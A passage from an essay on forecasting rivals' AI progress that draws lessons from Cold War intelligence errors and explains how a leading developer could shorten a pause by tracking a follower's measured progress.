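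The forecast should state which assumption affects the date most and what the date would be without it. The CIA did not do this in 1948, when it raised its estimate of Soviet uranium but kept its date for the bomb. If AI analysts believe that a lack of chips will hold China back, they should decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. For example, a Chinese developer might train a model that needed more computing power than analysts thought the developer had. Analysts should not explain that away as the CIA explained away the calcium.

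Analysts also need to look for routes they are not already watching. In the past, they waited for plutonium from one Chinese reactor while China made uranium for its bomb elsewhere, and they followed one failing North Korean missile while engineers developed another engine. For AI, such routes include smuggled or rented chips, a more efficient training method and a stolen model.

Old forecasts should stay on record next to new ones, so that readers can see whether "one year away" has meant a different date each time. Publishing forecasters' disagreements, and what each forecaster stands to gain, also helps. Independent forecasters can still be wrong, and the State Department's missile forecasts were nearly as bad as the Air Force's. But policymakers who saw the whole range of forecasts in 1960 at least knew that the evidence was weak.

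Finally, a leader can adjust the length of a pause as it measures the follower's progress, instead of fixing it at the start. Suppose a follower is seven months behind on the usual tests and analysts expect it to need 12 months to match the paused leader. After three months, it should have covered a quarter of the gap, or a little under two months' worth of the leader's earlier progress. If tests show that it has covered three months' worth, it is moving at the leader's old speed. At that speed it will need four more months, so the total forecast should fall from 12 months to seven.

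One strong release could make the follower look faster than it is, so the leader should check results from several tests and more than one developer before it acts. But it can't wait until the follower has caught up, because testing a new model and restarting research both take time. If the two together would take three months, the leader has to decide whether to restart while the follower is still at least three months from catching up.
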